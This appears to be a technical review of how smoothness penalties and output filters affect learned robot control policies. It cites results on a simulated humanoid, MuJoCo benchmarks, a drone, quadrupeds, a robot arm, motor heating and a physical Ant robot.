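Smoothness penalties limited how well a simulated humanoid copied recorded human motion. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Athena-WBC*, trained controllers for an 80-kilogram robot on about 176 hours of motion recordings. The standard reward penalised large torques, fast joint motion and abrupt commands. They removed these penalties, kept those for exceeding joint and torque limits and for slipping feet, and tested the controllers on recordings not used in training.

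A trial counted as a success if the robot's height, heading and body parts stayed within fixed distances of the recording in every frame. Action rate is the average squared change in the commands, summed over all actuators.

| Smoothness penalty | Success, general motions | Success, hard motions | Action rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the reward | 98.18% | 91.81% | 0.54 |
| None | 99.46% | 95.33% | 1.46 |
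| In the training loss, CAPS type | 98.75% | 93.30% | 0.85 |
| In the training loss, Grad-CAPS type | 98.95% | 93.39% | 0.56 |

Without the penalties, the failure rate fell by about 70% on general motions and 43% on hard ones, while the action rate nearly tripled. Most of that increase was real jitter. The share of the command signal's power between 8 and 25 Hz rose from 0.9% to 6.3%, and it rose in almost all of the 4,319 test recordings.

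The jitter itself may not have helped the robot, because removing the effort costs also allowed stronger pushes, which fast kicks and changes of direction may need. The Grad-CAPS version also had no effort costs, and it kept 60% of the improvement on general motions and 45% on hard ones at almost the original action rate, so that part of the improvement didn't require rougher control.

The rest may have required abrupt commands, or the regulariser may have made learning harder. The ranking also depends on how closely the robot has to follow the recording. In a score that combines strict and loose limits, the Grad-CAPS version did slightly better on hard motions than the version without penalties, 0.735 against 0.729. All four versions completed one recording of a person running backwards, so jitter was not needed for that motion. The average command change per step was 4.57 without penalties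 and 1.32 with Grad-CAPS.

Jiang and colleagues' task also gives the agent less freedom than the usual locomotion tasks. An agent rewarded for speed can settle on any gait that works with smooth commands, while their humanoid has to reproduce a recorded movement at its recorded pace.

### How much smoothing a gait can take

The control frequency determines whether a temporal penalty removes only jitter or also slows the stride. The penalty grows with the squared change from one command to the next. The table gives the average squared change for one motor.

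| Command signal | 125 steps per second (Hopper, Walker2d) | 20 steps per second (Ant) |
|---|---|---|
| Full-strength sine wave, 2 cycles per second | 0.005 | 0.19 |
| Full-strength square wave, 2 cycles per second | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| Shaking by 0.3 to either side at every step | 0.36 | 0.36 |

On Hopper and Walker2d, the shaking adds about 70 times as much penalty as the smooth stride, so a moderate penalty weight can remove the shaking while barely affecting the stride. Rounding off bang-bang switches as well would take a larger weight, and a very large one would weaken the stride. On Ant, the shaking adds less than twice as much penalty as the stride, so a weight large enough to remove the shaking also affects the stride.

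A constant full-weight penalty lowered SAC's return on Ant but not on Hopper or Walker2d. Raising the weight of Kobayashi and Yamanaka's revised L2C2 also made ants trained with SAC move more smoothly but lowered their return, though they could still walk. Kobayashi and Yamanaka attribute the lower return to the task, which rewards speed. Ants trained with PPO, by contrast, became very smooth and got a higher return, but they started from a poor gait.

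The type of penalty also affects returns. Ahn and colleagues tuned several methods to the same smoothness scores on Hopper and Walker2d. Returns were similar under moderate smoothing, but under strong smoothing a temporal term alone kept much more of the return than a spatial term alone. The spatial term also suppresses reactions to changes that the body doesn't normally go through.

Commands can become smoother and larger at the same time. In several of Kobayashi and Yamanaka's tests on other tasks, the revised L2C2 reduced the change between commands while their average size increased.

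None of these experiments smoothed a policy that scores as well as the best published ones. On Ant, SAC with CATS earned 4,251, while SimbaV2 earns 7,429 without a smoothness penalty. On Hopper, SAC with CATS earned 3,046, while TD3, with some of the roughest commands recorded, reached 3,595 in the *POISE* experiments. Different learning algorithms and settings may explain these gaps. Adding CATS to SimbaV2 would show whether the fastest gaits can also be smooth.

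## What rough control does to physical robots

On physical robots, researchers can measure some harmful effects of rough control that the simulated tasks leave out. They have done this on a drone, a robot arm and several walking robots, but have seldom compared a rough policy directly with a smooth one.

### Current drawn by a drone

The clearest measurement comes from a quadrotor, a four-propeller drone, rather than a walking robot. Mysore and colleagues trained controllers in simulation and then flew them on the drone. The pilot requests a rate of rotation around each axis, and the controller sets the motors to match it. The comparison included a classical controller and Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller whose reward was designed to encourage smooth commands. The smoothness scores in the table are in thousandths.

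| Controller | Tracking error in flight (degrees per second) | Current in flight (amps) | Smoothness score, simulation | Smoothness score, flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.29 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 3.23 | 4.3 |
| PPO, temporal term only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 0.056 | 1.10 |
| PPO, spatial term only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.021 | 0.37 |
| PPO with CAPS (both terms) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.021 | 0.16 |

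The PPO rows are averages over ten agents, while the Neuroflight row is its developers' single best agent. The CAPS agents drew 79% less current than Neuroflight, but their tracking error was 79% larger, so part of the reduction may come from gentler flying. Comparing Neuroflight with the classical controller is fairer because they tracked about equally well. Neuroflight drew 2.8 times as much current, and its smoothness score was about ten times as high. Even in this comparison, the current readings don't separate the effect of shaking from that of running the motors harder on average.

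Current also doesn't follow the smoothness score closely. The agents with only the temporal term scored nearly three times as high as the classical controller but drew slightly less current.

The agents' control was rougher in flight than in simulation. The CAPS agents' score was about 8 times as high in flight, and the scores of the agents with only one of the two terms were 18 to 20 times as high. Xie and colleagues attribute this kind of change to sensor noise and imperfect motors, which amplify rapid commands until the shaking becomes visible. According to Mysore and colleagues, Neuroflight's oscillations could overheat the motors or make the drone unflyable. They report that only a handful of Neuroflight's agents were fit to fly, while all the CAPS agents were.

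Rough control may affect a walking robot quite differently from a propeller-driven one. Leg motors reverse during every stride, carry weight even when the robot stands still, and take the shock of each footfall, whereas a propeller turns continuously in air.

### Quadrupeds trained in a randomised simulator

Christmann and colleagues tested their smoothing methods on a real four-legged robot, using the same three tasks as in simulation: imitating a pacing gait, following a set velocity and standing on the hind legs. They computed the return and smoothness score from 6-second recordings. All the methods performed the tasks about equally well. Every method was smoother than plain PPO at following a velocity, but several were rougher on the other two tasks. L2C2 and its combination with LipsNet did best overall.

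The differences between methods were smaller on the robot than in simulation, probably because the policies were trained in a randomised simulator, a common way to help a policy cope with a robot that differs from the model. Christmann and colleagues varied the robot's mass by 5%, the stiffness of its joint control by 10% and the ground friction between 0.1 and 1.5, and they added errors to the sensor readings. A plain PPO policy trained without any of this was much rougher on the robot.

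Training with sensor noise favours policies that respond less steeply to their readings. If the command changes by 50 for each unit of a joint reading, an error of 0.02 moves it by 1, half of its full range. At 5 per unit, the same error moves it by only 0.1. A steep response may not reduce reward when readings are perfect, but with noisy readings it shakes the body at every step. Randomising friction and mass similarly discourages gaits that depend on exact timing. The spatial term of CAPS also flattens the response, so it adds less when training already includes randomisation.

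This explanation is plausible, but Christmann and colleagues did not vary the factors separately. Randomisation should also smooth the policy's actions less when shaking hardly affects the reward, as with torque commands to a heavy body.

The policies differed most outside normal operation. When the experimenters lifted the robot or flipped it over, the plain policies tended to produce sudden bursts of rapid oscillation, which could damage the hardware. The policy with LipsNet and L2C2 stopped moving until the robot was back on its feet. Christmann and colleagues never ran the handstand policy trained without randomisation, because they feared it would break the robot. Leaving it out probably makes rough control look less harmful than it is. They also did not measure current, heat or wear.

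### A robot arm that has to hold still

Ahn and colleagues tested CATS on a Franka Research 3, a fixed robot arm, and deliberately left out randomisation. In one task, the arm had to move its tip to a target and keep it nearby for one second. In the other, it had to place a cube within 5 centimetres of a target. The policies used camera images and joint readings, and their rewards included no smoothness penalties. For each method, they tested the policy with the highest success rate in simulation.

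| Measure | PPO | PPO with CAPS | PPO with CATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach within 10 cm, simulation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reach within 10 cm, real arm | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Reach within 5 cm, real arm | 1 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Cube placed, simulation | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Cube placed, real arm | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Smoothness score, reaching, real arm | 6.10 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

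In simulation, the three policies performed indistinguishably when success meant being within 10 centimetres of the target, although PPO's smoothness score (higher means rougher) was already about 40 times that of the others. On the real arm, PPO oscillated more widely than it had in simulation and failed the task because it could not stay near the target.

Placing the cube was affected less, because the arm only had to get close and let go, and ten attempts are too few to rank the methods. The reaching result also comes from only one policy per method. Even the smooth policies usually missed the 5-centimetre limit, which they had met almost every time in simulation, so jitter was only one of the problems in transferring the policies to the real arm.

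### Heat and energy in walking robots

Heat often stops a legged robot before its battery is empty. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) measured this on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot weighing about 16 kilograms. Carrying 5 kilograms at 1 metre per second under an ordinary learned policy, the robot shut down after 19 minutes because a motor had overheated. Under a policy trained with a reward for cooler motors, it walked for 174 minutes, until the battery was empty, and drew 142 watts instead of 244.

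The longer run came from a different posture as well as lower torque. The first policy walked in a crouch, which loads the knees, and the second walked on straighter legs. Ségas and colleagues did not measure jitter. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) describes a similar result with a 3-kilogram load. A knee motor overheated after 7 minutes under the ordinary policy, while a policy trained with a temperature reward walked for more than 26 minutes.

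Still, the thermal model of Ségas and colleagues can be used to estimate how much heat jitter would add. The heat in a hip or thigh motor is about 0.49 watts times the square of the torque in newton-metres. If the torque swings 4.5 newton-metres above and below the value the gait needs, the average square rises by 20, which adds about 10 watts. By their figures, 10 watts eventually make a motor roughly 20 °C hotter. A motor warms so slowly that variations in heating faster than one cycle per second average out.

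This slow heating is also hard for a learning algorithm to detect. Those 10 watts raise the temperature by only half a degree over 20 seconds, which is longer than a typical training episode. Ségas and colleagues therefore rewarded a low predicted final temperature, calculated from the torques and joint speeds of the current gait.

In simulation with the 5-kilogram load, an ordinary penalty on squared torque also lowered the predicted final temperature of the hottest motor from 131 to 80 °C, below the roughly 86 °C at which the robot shuts down. The special reward lowered it to 72 °C. The torque penalty resembles Gymnasium's action cost, but Ségas and colleagues gave it the largest weight at which the policies still learned to walk on every terrain.

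Few reports compare smoothness on legged hardware. Kobayashi and Yamanaka found that with their revised L2C2, a real quadruped walked more smoothly and efficiently and coped well with sudden changes in the requested speed. Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, put explicit limits on joint motion and tested the result on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The commands to its upper body changed 2.5 times less from step to step than under a policy trained with smoothness rewards. The gap could be larger against a policy trained without any smoothing.

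Panchal and colleagues limited joint acceleration to 20 radians per second squared in the arms but allowed 600 in the legs and waist. Legs need quick reactions to absorb shocks from uneven ground, so a single smoothness target for the whole body would either leave the arms shaking or slow the legs.

### Why not filter the output?

Engineers have a standard remedy for a shaky signal, a filter between the controller and the motor. A common one is the exponential moving average:

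b_t = α·a_t + (1 - α)·b_t-1

Here a_t is the policy's command and b_t is the command that the motor receives. With α = 0.2, each new command counts for 20% and the filter's previous output for 80%. The filter shrinks a command that alternates between +1 and -1 at every control step to 11% of its size. But at 50 control steps per second, it also shrinks a stride command of 2 cycles per second to 67% of its size and delays it by 58 milliseconds.

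A policy trained without this delay can overshoot. In the tracking task of Mysore and colleagues, the ideal policy sends a command equal to the gap between the number and its target, which closes the gap in one step. If the gap is 1 and the same policy acts through the filter, the number moves by only 0.2 in the first step. The policy therefore keeps sending commands toward the target, and the filter is still passing on earlier ones after the number gets there. The number overshoots by 0.48 and oscillates several times before it settles. If each command instead arrived in full but two steps late, the oscillations would grow without limit.

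Mysore and colleagues saw both kinds of failure when they filtered a well-trained policy on this task, using three filters they had tuned to work well with a classical controller. The moving average and median filters caused slight overshoot and oscillation. The third filter, which computes a weighted sum of a fixed number of recent commands, made the policy lose control completely. Xie and colleagues add that filters make a simulated character respond less well to pushes and can spoil fast movements.

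One answer is to train the policy with the filter in place, so that it learns to allow for the delay. But the filter's output also depends on its past outputs, so the same command can have different effects at two moments that look identical to the policy. In preliminary tests by Mysore and colleagues, policies trained this way could fail to learn at all.

The policy can handle the filter if it also observes the filter's memory. For the moving average, the previous output b_t-1 is enough and adds one number per actuator, or 12 for a typical quadruped. Other filters may need a longer list of past commands. Mysore and colleagues succeeded with filters and histories on simple tasks but not on the drone, and they suspect its more complex dynamics were the cause.

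Despite that failure, filters may still be suitable in other cases. Christmann and colleagues call filtering effective and common in robotics. For example, *Comparative Study on Agility, Efficiency, and Impact Absorption of Bipedal Robots* (2026) applied a moving average with α = 0.2 to the joint commands when training two-legged robots in simulation. However, Christmann and colleagues warn that handling the history requires a larger network and that the raw commands may jitter even more before filtering.

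### From benchmark policies to real machines

Most of this evidence bears only indirectly on policies for HalfCheetah or the Control Suite. Those policies set torques directly, while most of the walking robots here receive target joint angles. The robots' policies were also trained with protections that benchmark policies lack, such as randomisation or smoothness rewards. In simulation, Christmann and colleagues' plain PPO policies scored between 0.40 and 0.68 on the four-legged robot's tasks and 1.94 on Ant. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but a typical benchmark policy may well be rougher than any policy these engineers were willing to run on a robot.

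*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical version of Gymnasium's Ant, one third the size and with the same eight joints, and a matching MuJoCo simulation. In early experiments, policies earned high rewards in the simulation by rapidly jittering the feet in a bang-bang fashion. The simulated ant slid forwards, but the real robot did not move that way.

In this case, jitter did raise the return, by exploiting an error in the contact model. Lupu and colleagues adjusted the softness and damping of the simulated contacts and checked that rapid shaking no longer moved the ant. They also gave the simulated motors a lag of 0.12 seconds, which reduces an oscillation at 10 cycles per second to about 13% of its size. Ten policies trained in the corrected simulation all walked on the real robot with some success, but the fastest in simulation came only sixth on the robot.

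Lupu and colleagues describe the jittering gait but don't report its return, and their ant receives target angles instead of torques, so policies on the standard Ant may gain little or nothing from the same gait. Still, their example shows that a high MuJoCo return can depend on contact forces that a real floor doesn't produce.

None of these studies compared how quickly rough and smooth policies wear out a robot. The Open Ant's builders found worn feet, cracked legs and damaged plastic gears, but they attribute the damage mainly to impacts, loads and accumulated stress. Researchers can read the robot's motor load and temperature, so running it with and without a smoothness regulariser would provide this comparison on a body similar to the benchmark's.
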